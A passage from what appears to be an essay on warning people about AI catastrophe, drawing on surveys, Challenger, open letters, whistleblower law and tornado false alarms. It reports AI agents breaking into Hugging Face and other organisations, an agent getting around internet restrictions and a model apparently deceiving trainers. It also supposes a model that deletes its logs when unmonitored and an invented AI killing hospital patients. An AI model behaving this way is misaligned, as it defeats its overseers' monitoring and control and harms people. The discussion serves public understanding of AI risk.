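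In 2023 a much larger survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. These results don't support Ruth if she says the field shares her fears, or her critics if they say it thinks the risk is zero.

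To find the beliefs behind such numbers, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field describes two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first group tended to know less about AI safety. Overall, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

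Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, which is possible, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. About one respondent in ten was a safety researcher, who would both know the jargon and fear the danger. Including them could produce a correlation even if teaching engineers the jargon did not change their views. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and few of them worked in industry.

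A more useful result for Ruth is that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both, so someone can think the risks are overstated and still accept that checking for them is part of their job.

### People who accept the danger and keep building

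The journalist Jasmine Sun has been talking off the record to researchers at the leading AI companies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), she describes people who expect mass job losses, some of whom think their technology might kill everyone. Many believe success would bring cures for all diseases and enormous wealth. Many also think someone will build superintelligence regardless, so they may as well be in a position to influence it. Others want a financial stake in the future before the disruption arrives. Sun's subjects include friends and acquaintances, so her reporting shows that these motives exist but not how common each is.

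People who work at AI companies don't need Ruth or any other outsider to tell them that AI could end the world, because the subject already comes up at their own conferences. At NeurIPS, a large AI conference, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that she kept hearing researchers discuss mass unemployment and human extinction instead of immediate harms such as chatbot addiction. In *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, Landymore relays her remarks from a report in *The Atlantic*.

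Sun has also met a few influential people who don't care whether humans stay in control. One told her he was worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge. She doesn't think this view is common at the companies. Warning him that humans could lose control wouldn't work, because he would welcome that. Ruth could only argue with him about whether humans matter, and she might reasonably decide that the public should hear about him instead.

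### Two different conversations

If an engineer rejects the danger, Ruth should ask which step of the argument he doubts. If he says that people can always switch an AI off, she can ask how anyone would have known to do so while OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face. If he says that the forecasts just extend a line on a graph, as one of Field's respondents complained, she should make her case without the graph. She should want to hear his objections, because he may know of a flaw in her argument.

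An engineer who accepts the danger usually makes an argument about competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. On this view, a company that stops alone loses its influence and the danger stays about the same.

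If this is right, leaving wouldn't stop the race, but that doesn't show that staying helps or excuse keeping quiet. Ruth could ask the engineer what his company has done more safely because he was there, and which test result would make him refuse to work on a release. She could also ask whether he would support rules that bound every company at once. Someone who builds AI only because nobody can stop the race alone has a strong reason to support such rules, and he can do so without resigning.

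### Condemnation or cooperation

Ruth could also tell the engineer that what he is doing is wrong. If he believes his work has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, he is imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it, and we would condemn an airline or a drug company for imposing a much smaller risk. If she avoids moral language to keep the conversation pleasant, she may mislead him about what she thinks.

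Condemnation may also affect people it isn't aimed at. Sun says that AI talent is extremely scarce and that status influences which jobs young people take. "Doomer" is now a low-status label in Silicon Valley, and she worries that this puts people off safety work. If building superintelligence carried the stigma instead, some talented graduates might do something else. Critics who are friendly with company employees also risk losing those friendships. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 safety experts about their movement's mistakes, and a common answer was that it had encouraged the race by supporting the leading companies.

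Another common answer was that the movement had put people off by pushing weird or extreme views. Many of the experts criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but McLean couldn't get an interview with anyone there, so some of the bluntest speakers had no chance to reply.

The best argument for cooperation is that a successful campaign of condemnation might drive out the conscientious engineers, who are capable of shame, and leave the work to people who don't care. Insiders can also notice a bad test result or tell a regulator where to look, which outsiders can't do, and they are less likely to confide in someone who has called them murderers.

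Ruth can use different tones with different people. Chief executives make decisions that affect the public, so she can fairly criticise them in public. A junior engineer can't change company policy, and naming him online would mostly expose him to danger from strangers. Somebody has already thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, so anyone who condemns AI developers should say plainly that she opposes violence.

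In a private conversation, a specific technical concern gives an engineer something to work on. Ruth could ask how his team would notice a model that behaves well only during tests. A public appeal can be specific too. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026). They cited alarming behaviour by AI models and called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development until they had made progress on safety. The companies could act on this request, and the lawmakers could follow up with another law.

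### The night before Challenger

An employee who warns her own superiors has access that Ruth lacks, but they can still overrule her after listening carefully. One of the best-documented cases of this preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986.

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets, whose sections met at joints sealed with rubber O-rings. Six months before the Challenger disaster, the engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote a memo to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, warning that a failed joint could kill the crew. Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) reproduces the memo. Boisjoly recalls in Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background* that it finally got him an official team to work on the seals. But his boss stamped it "company private", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to investigators.

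On January 27, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) published testimony about that evening's teleconference between NASA and Thiokol. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint, and that the 53°F flight had let a lot of soot past the seals. Someone objected that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

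George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague made their case again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they weren't getting through. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch, and when NASA asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. A seal failed the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

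Before a flight, Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he didn't notice the switch until days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that the engineers couldn't have proved the seals would fail, because five of them held even on the day of the disaster. Anyone who warns of a risk rather than a certainty has the same difficulty. Priya can't prove that a model with a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe will cause one.

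The engineers could still have made a stronger case. NASA officials said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, and the debate had focused on flights with damaged seals. The commission later added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights.

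The warning also didn't get high enough in the organisation. Late that night Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, called the head of the shuttle programme about the weather facing the recovery ships. He didn't mention the seals, because he thought managers at his level had settled the matter. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard about Thiokol's objections.

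We remember Boisjoly because he was right. Launches that worry an engineer but go well don't lead to inquiries, so his case can't show how often managers should give way. It is also simpler than most AI cases, because the engineers were arguing about a known part and a temperature limit. In a survey cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". People who agree on that could still disagree about whether a particular capability is dangerous enough, as Thiokol and NASA disagreed about whether it was safe to launch. Priya should try to get her managers to define "sufficiently" before the test, while nobody knows who will dislike the result.

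### Why employees keep quiet

Research on employee voice (what workers tell their superiors about problems) suggests many warnings never get as far as Boisjoly's did. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, often because they feared people would see them as troublemakers.

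In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that employees also follow unspoken rules, including that you need solid data before you speak and that you shouldn't go over your boss's head. Both rules are usually sensible, but there won't be solid data on a danger that nobody has measured yet.

Speaking up can also hurt an employee's standing. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris reported that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who made supportive suggestions, and were less likely to back their ideas. None of these studies covered AI companies, where scarce talent may give employees more leverage. But a warning about a release is almost by definition a challenge, so Priya should at least avoid making it sound like an attack on her manager.

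### Rewriting an angry message

Suppose Priya has found something alarming three days before a release. Her first draft to the manager in charge reads:

> "Are we seriously shipping this on Thursday? Everyone on the team knows the model is only pretending to behave, and you'd all rather beat the competition than keep people alive. When this goes wrong, it's on you."

The manager will probably reply to the insult. He can't check what "everyone knows", and Priya hasn't asked him to do anything. A better version would be:

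> "Yesterday we gave the model 400 tasks in which it could delete its own activity logs. It did so in 14 of the 200 runs where we told it nobody was monitoring, and in none of the 200 where we told it somebody was. If it does this when customers use it, our monitoring could miss the behaviour we most need to catch. I'm sure of the counts, and Tomás repeated the test with similar results. I'm about 70% confident that the model is reacting to whether we're watching and not to some quirk in our wording. We should know after three more days of tests. I recommend delaying Thursday's release. Please decide by noon tomorrow. If you go ahead, please write down what convinced you it's safe, and send this message to the release committee, who haven't seen it."

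In the new message, Priya states what she observed, what it could lead to, how sure she is and what she needs her manager to decide. She includes the 200 runs in which nothing happened because her evidence is the contrast with those runs. Her last request makes the manager responsible for showing that the release is safe and gets the warning to people who can overrule him.

She isn't being evasive by leaving out her opinion of his motives, since she doesn't know them and the decision doesn't depend on them. If he asks whether she thinks the company is reckless, she should tell him. A calm message may still fail, as Boisjoly's charts did, and then she has to decide whether to take the warning to someone more senior, join with colleagues or go outside the company.

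### Speaking together

An employee who objects alone is easy to dismiss as a crank. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter urging limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers thought officials were exploiting each company's fear that the others would give in, a tactic that works only if "none of us know where the others stand". A letter like this can show both a worried engineer and her employer that she isn't alone.

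In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter about AI risk that became known as "Right to Warn". The Hill reports that six of them stayed anonymous. The signers said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault, and they asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

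The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, had 1,134 signatories at launch. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

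In the copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 signatories, or 24%, are anonymous. That is a smaller share than in 2024, which is unsurprising when the boss has signed too, but it is more striking that so many still hid their names. The signatories were also a small minority of staff, at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's by one count. That count used LinkedIn figures, which presumably include people in sales and accounts. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

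Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the open letter's wording as close to the strongest that so many important people would sign. He considers it a strength that the letter doesn't spell out the existential threat. Nate Soares, whom he quotes, thinks the letter still plays down the danger. Soares approves of its warning that AI could advance beyond human control, but objects to its opening, which says that a better future is possible and "not guaranteed". He compares this opening to engineers praising the commute across a bridge that may collapse. He also thinks readers will take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack companies, while many signatories mean the end of humanity.

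Mowshowitz agrees that this ambiguity is deliberate. Signatories who feared extinction could say so beside their names, and some did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must coordinate to survive. But only 70 signatories had left a comment at launch, so most readers had to guess what the rest feared.

Unlike the 2024 letter, which asked companies to give something up, the 2026 letter asked the government to prepare for a decision that may never come. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, so it wasn't purely a message from workers to their bosses and is weaker evidence of dissent inside the companies. OpenAI's involvement may also have made the letter more useful in Washington, because officials could no longer assume that the companies would oppose any attempt to slow them down.

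### Legal protection

Boisjoly gave his memo to the Rogers Commission, and Letters of Note reports that resentful colleagues shunned him until he left Thiokol. Two years after the Challenger disaster, he won an award for scientific freedom and responsibility. Today, an AI researcher who takes a warning outside her company has some legal protection, but it depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells.

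Whistleblower laws often protect people who report illegal conduct, but building a dangerous AI model may be legal. In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate. It would forbid employers to punish staff for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or violations. As introduced, the bill counts failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety as a violation, even if no other law forbids it. Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from going to the government. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, although 22 groups had backed it, according to Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower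 Protection Act*.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, already provides narrower protection. It shields employees of large AI developers whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a superior who can act on it. An engineer in another role may not qualify. The law also requires those developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, existing whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. None of these laws gives an employee a general right to post a company's secrets online, so Priya should see a lawyer before she sends anything outside the company.

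### Did arguments or incidents cause the pauses?

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026. The timing suggests that incidents and governments contributed more to this than years of warnings did.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after government officials found it had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the later attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until late August. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused more work in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. After disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly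 configured tests, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

The companies had known the arguments for years without pausing in this way, then paused within weeks of the incidents, which is good evidence that the incidents mattered. The arguments may still have helped, because people have to interpret an incident before they can respond to it. NASA and Thiokol saw damaged seals on flight after flight, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that they came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Each safe landing made the damage look more normal. OpenAI could have blamed the Hugging Face attack on a faulty test environment and only repaired the environment. Years of warnings about AI escaping human control may be part of the reason it did more, though nobody can know what it would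 have done without them.

The pauses also weaken the excuse that a company can't slow down alone. "Pacing the Frontier" stresses the competitive pressure against doing so, but that summer OpenAI stopped part of its training without waiting for an international agreement. A pause of two years rather than two weeks might well need the agreement the signatories want. Still, when Priya's manager says that the company can't wait three days for her tests, she can cite OpenAI's pause as a precedent.

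## Warning again: false alarms, missed dates and real incidents

Suppose Priya gets her three extra days and the tests find only a quirk in the wording. The release goes out late, nothing bad happens, and her manager remembers that she held it up for nothing. She may still have been right to ask. People who warn about extinction have the same problem on a larger scale, because they have been warning for years and the catastrophe hasn't happened.

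### Why a justified warning usually comes to nothing

Forecasters use the cost-loss rule, under which a precaution is worth taking when the probability of a loss (p) multiplied by its size (L) is greater than the cost of acting (C), or p × L > C.

A town council has to decide whether to salt its roads. If salting costs 1 and a night of crashes on ice costs 50, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. If the forecast gives a 5% chance of ice on each of twenty nights, the council spends 20 by salting every time. It can expect ice on one of those nights, so doing nothing would cost about 50. But on the other nineteen nights, residents see lorries salting roads that don't freeze. There is also a 36% chance that none of the twenty nights brings ice, which would make the council look foolish even though all twenty decisions were good.

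Ruth should expect an even longer wait. If her 15% over twenty years is spread evenly, the risk in any one year is about 0.8%, so next year will almost certainly be quiet even if she is right. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her estimate is correct and a 50% chance that there is no danger. After five quiet years, he should lower the chance that she is right to 49%. If she had instead told him there was a 90% chance of catastrophe within those five years, he should lower the chance that she is right to 9%.

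### A danger that can happen only once

The council can check its forecaster's 5% warnings by seeing whether ice follows about one in twenty of them, but nobody can check Ruth's 15% that way. People do apply the rule sensibly to single decisions, such as insuring a house that will probably never burn down, but they know how often houses burn and roughly what theirs is worth.

Nobody knows what number to put on human extinction. If we treat the loss as infinite, the rule implies that we should accept any finite loss to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, which is Pascal's mugging again. The harm from acting is uncertain too, since a long halt to AI might delay medicines that would have saved millions of people.

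The simple rule also assumes that the precaution works completely. If it only lowers the probability, we should multiply the loss by that reduction. In the earlier example, government action cut the risk from 15% to 2%, so it would be worth taking if the loss were more than about eight times the cost. A reporting law that cut the risk from 15% to 14.9% would be worth it only if the loss were more than a thousand times the cost. The loss from extinction might well be large enough to justify both, but Ruth still has to say how much a measure would help, not just how terrible the danger is.

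Many sceptics would rather wait for better evidence. That makes sense if the precaution won't be much harder or more expensive to take later and the evidence will arrive before the loss. For example, someone worried about ice tomorrow night can wait for tomorrow's weather forecast. People disagree about whether clear evidence about superintelligence would come in time.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

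In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off by mistake. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor describes driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else is coming. One resident says she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, though she knows waiting is probably the wrong decision.

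Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most closely in American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. They had no record of who took shelter, so they inferred the effect from the casualties.

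In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of each event what they had done. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But a county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were. Almost 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the link between false alarms and sheltering, since it is hard to see how people could react to a rate they haven't noticed.

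Later work points the other way. Lim, Liu and Egnoto analysed four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take action. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia for *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022). Most of the dead had lived in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. So few interviews can't settle the statistical dispute, but they suggest that officials sometimes blame complacency when people lack a way to protect themselves.

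Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms better than surveys can. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was wrong more often for some groups than for others. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn claimed a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect among their 354 participants. Lim and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence against such an effect.

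The experiments give more consistent results on how to word a warning. LeClerc and Joslyn found that people followed advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast included a probability. In Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), students played a hundred rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. A recommendation alone worked well when it told them to do what was usually the better choice. A probability was more persuasive when they needed to do something unusual, because a recommendation that sounded certain lost more credibility when it turned out to be unnecessary. Giving both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefit of each.

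Warnings about AI nearly always ask people to do something unusual, so Ruth has some reason to give her 15% alongside her request. But unlike a tornado forecaster, she can never restore her credibility by being right, because her warning is about extinction. A forecaster who is wrong three times out of four is right the fourth time, which reminds everyone why they should shelter.

### When the precaution works

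A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the harm. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and programmers found and fixed many real faults. When the date passed with few serious failures, many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. However, countries such as Italy that had prepared much less also had few failures, so some of the money was probably wasted.

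A campaigner could excuse any failed prediction by saying that the warning prevented the disaster. She should claim this only if she can point to what people did differently and to a fault that they found and fixed. If Priya's tests confirm that the model deletes its logs when nobody is watching, and her colleagues correct this before release, she can show her manager what the delay achieved.

### What happened to three AI warnings

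In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. It released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have brought up the episode ever since.

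Researchers had to wait nine months because of OpenAI's caution, which may have been reasonable to find out whether GPT-2 would be misused. But OpenAI hadn't said how likely it thought misuse was, so nobody can judge whether it overestimated the danger. It also hadn't claimed that GPT-2 might end the world, so we can learn little from the episode about warnings of that kind.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major company announced a pause, and six months later no catastrophe had occurred. That doesn't refute the letter, which contained no prediction of a catastrophe by then. Its supporters can't credit a pause for the outcome either, because there wasn't one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company less than four months later, and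 that did more to discredit the appeal than the absence of a catastrophe did.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a fairer test because it made detailed predictions. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings it later kills almost everyone. In February 2026, some of the forecasters graded the predictions for 2025. They found that AI had progressed at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace on the things they could measure, and that most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event predicted for late 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen in early 2029, about 46 months after publication. That is a real miss, although a prediction that AI would stall would have been further off.

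The forecasters have explained that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. This means they thought the big events were more likely than not to come after 2027, though few people who see the title will learn that.

Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned predictions of how AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored 50%. A listener who has been told that AI always advances more slowly than predicted should hear about this case too.

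### Giving a date

Forecasting can hurt the reputation even of people who are good at it. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst whose audience can't tell whether he is an expert or a quack. Any prediction he makes hurts his reputation for a while, and his reputation slowly improves if he says nothing. Real audiences may behave differently, but this would explain why a cautious researcher avoids giving dates. But a warning without a date, such as "AI might kill us some day", can never turn out to be wrong, so people can't use it to judge the speaker.

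Ruth can give several dates with a probability for each, and say what would change her mind:

"I can't tell you a year. If nobody reins in the companies, I'd put the chance at about 4% within five years, 8% within ten and 15% within twenty. If AI still can't do a week of office work without help by 2030, I've overestimated how fast it's improving, and I'll push those estimates back to later dates."

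She should also keep her claim about speed separate from her claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If AI develops more slowly than she predicted, a superintelligence may still be just as hard to control when it arrives. But if both claims came from the same people reasoning in the same way, being badly wrong about one is some reason to doubt the other.

### Admitting a mistake

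The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust. Opponents may quote an admission of error for years, but they can quote the failed prediction anyway, and the failure looks worse if the speaker has never mentioned it.

Suppose a leaflet of Ruth's from 2025 said that half the office jobs in her town would be gone by the summer of 2026. She could put this at the top of the next one:

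"Last year I wrote that half the office jobs here would be gone by this summer. I was wrong, and most of them are still here. I assumed that firms would replace people as soon as the software could do the work, and I had no good evidence for that. You should trust my dates less than you did. I'm still worried about losing control of AI, because my reasons for that worry never depended on the jobs forecast."

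She repeats the prediction as she made it and doesn't say she was merely early, because she doesn't know that. She also says where her reasoning went wrong, which helps readers decide whether to believe the rest of the leaflet. Before printing the leaflet, she needs to check that her other fears didn't depend on the forecast.

### Why an accident doesn't explain itself

Some people who fear AI expect a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that will convince everyone in time. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues against relying on this in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025). Elmore imagines an AI that runs machines in intensive care and kills several thousand patients because it has decided this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. A family suspects murder. By the time investigators find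 the cause, most people have lost interest, and some of the rest are debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all.

Her story is invented, but the problem is real. A comment under her essay quotes the writer Gwern, who says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." He was discussing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023. People could take the threats as an early sign of something dangerous, but many laughed because the chatbot couldn't carry them out. Thiokol's managers had made a similar mistake about Challenger's seals, when each safe landing reassured them.

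Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would be evidence of danger, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports her view, since most people in the Engagious focus groups hadn't heard of it and became alarmed only when someone explained it. She would prepare people by teaching them a general view of why AI is dangerous rather than a detailed scenario, which they tend to mistake for a prediction.

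The weakness of a general view is that almost any bad news about computers will seem to confirm it. Ruth could guard against this by writing down in advance what she would count as evidence. An AI that breaks a restriction without being told to and hides what it did would support her fear of losing control, but a criminal using a chatbot to write scam emails would not. If AI agents became much more capable over several years and hardly ever broke restrictions and hid it, she should lower her estimate of the risk.

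Elmore also complains about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models appeared to deceive its trainers. She says everyone in AI safety had agreed beforehand that such a result would mean shutting everything down. Instead, she says, the researchers scolded journalists for misleading reports, and the opportunity passed. "Everyone" is surely too strong. If the reports were misleading, the researchers were right to correct them, even if that hurt the campaign.

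A shock can also push governments in the wrong direction. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States raced harder. After an AI accident, a minister could conclude that the country needs better AI than its rivals have. Stefan Torges, another commenter on Elmore's essay, points out that ChatGPT prompted a burst of policy-making, little of which lasted, and that using such opportunities takes a lot of preparation. For Ruth, this means having a specific request ready before an incident happens.

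### Speaking after an accident

Suppose something like Elmore's story happens, on a smaller scale, at a hospital near Ruth, and a reporter calls her that evening. She might say:

"Eleven people have died, and I'm very sorry for their families. I don't know whether the software caused the deaths, and I don't think anyone does yet. I'd like the hospital to keep all its records and let outside investigators see them. If the cause turns out to be a power cut, I'll say so."

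If investigators later find that the software deliberately shut off the machines, she can say this is the sort of behaviour she has been afraid of, but she should add that it doesn't show AI could kill everyone. If they find that a nurse typed in the wrong dose, she should say the deaths had nothing to do with her campaign.

People who have been mocked for years will feel vindicated when something goes wrong, and listeners notice this. John and colleagues found that people can suspect even a blameless messenger of wanting the bad news. Elmore calls it callous to hope for disasters that would help the cause. Ruth can't always help what she feels, but she can leave out "we warned you" and let the reporter look up what she said before.

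### Did people stop talking about extinction?

In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* claimed that after the alarm of 2023, "we just stopped talking about the end of the world." It gave no figures, and it was introducing a podcast interview with Nate Soares, so the Centre had an obvious reason to call the subject neglected.

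The claim is plausible for everyday conversation, because many people had by then got used to AI helping with homework and birthday parties. It fits politics less well, since British MPs proposed emergency shutdown powers that same month and Eli Crane raised the fear in Congress in April.

Falling interest wouldn't show that people had examined the danger and dismissed it. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many problems follows a cycle. People become alarmed about a problem and eager to solve it, then realise how much that would cost, get bored or discouraged, and move on to something else.

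The attack on Hugging Face, and then the employees' letter, the pauses in training and Jacob Coxon's thread, brought extinction back into the news that summer. It is much less clear that people gave the issue higher priority, since hardly anyone named technology when Gallup asked in the autumn about the country's biggest problem. Measuring what the summer changed would require asking the same people the same question before and after it.

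If Downs is right, attention will fall again. But he also observed that institutions set up while people care about a problem usually outlast public interest in it. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, near the height of the earlier alarm, and it survived a change of government and name. So while people are listening, Ruth would do better to ask for something permanent, such as a legal duty to report AI incidents, than for another statement of concern.

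## Testing whether a warning was heard

Polls can show that more people worry about AI than a year ago, but not whether Ruth's talks contributed. Campaigners have mostly relied on their impressions or asked people whether they changed their minds, and both methods tend to overstate a talk's effect. A proper experiment costs more, though less than Ruth might expect.

### Impressions and ratings

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson describes trying out arguments about AI risk on his friends and family. He came away thinking that people were sceptical because they didn't understand the risks, and that a short explanation often helped. But he also thanked his listeners in case they had been "just too polite to tell me to stop", and politeness can make an explanation seem more helpful than it was. Ruth can learn a little more from a conversation by asking the listener how he would explain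 her worry to a friend.

Wilson then ran a pilot study with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and the rest recruited online. Each read one of four short texts about AI risk and said whether it had changed their concern about catastrophe. He reports that 79% became more concerned and 2% less, and concludes that people's views are easy to influence.

Wilson's answer scale makes the 79% look better than it is. It had one option for less concern, one for no change and three for more concern, so people picking at random would have chosen "more" 60% of the time. Wilson also reports a "medium" effect on concern, but his statistic measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, and those differences could easily have been due to chance. With about 25 readers per text, he could reliably have detected only very large differences between any two texts, of about 0.8 standard deviations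 or more.

Even with a balanced scale, people are bad at reporting how their opinions changed. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, told Americans about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Of the Democrats asked directly, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants, chosen at random, read about Cornish without the accusation. Democrats supported him about equally whether or not they had read the accusation, but Republicans who had read it supported him about two points less on a seven-point scale. The Democrats had apparently used the direct question to say they disliked him.

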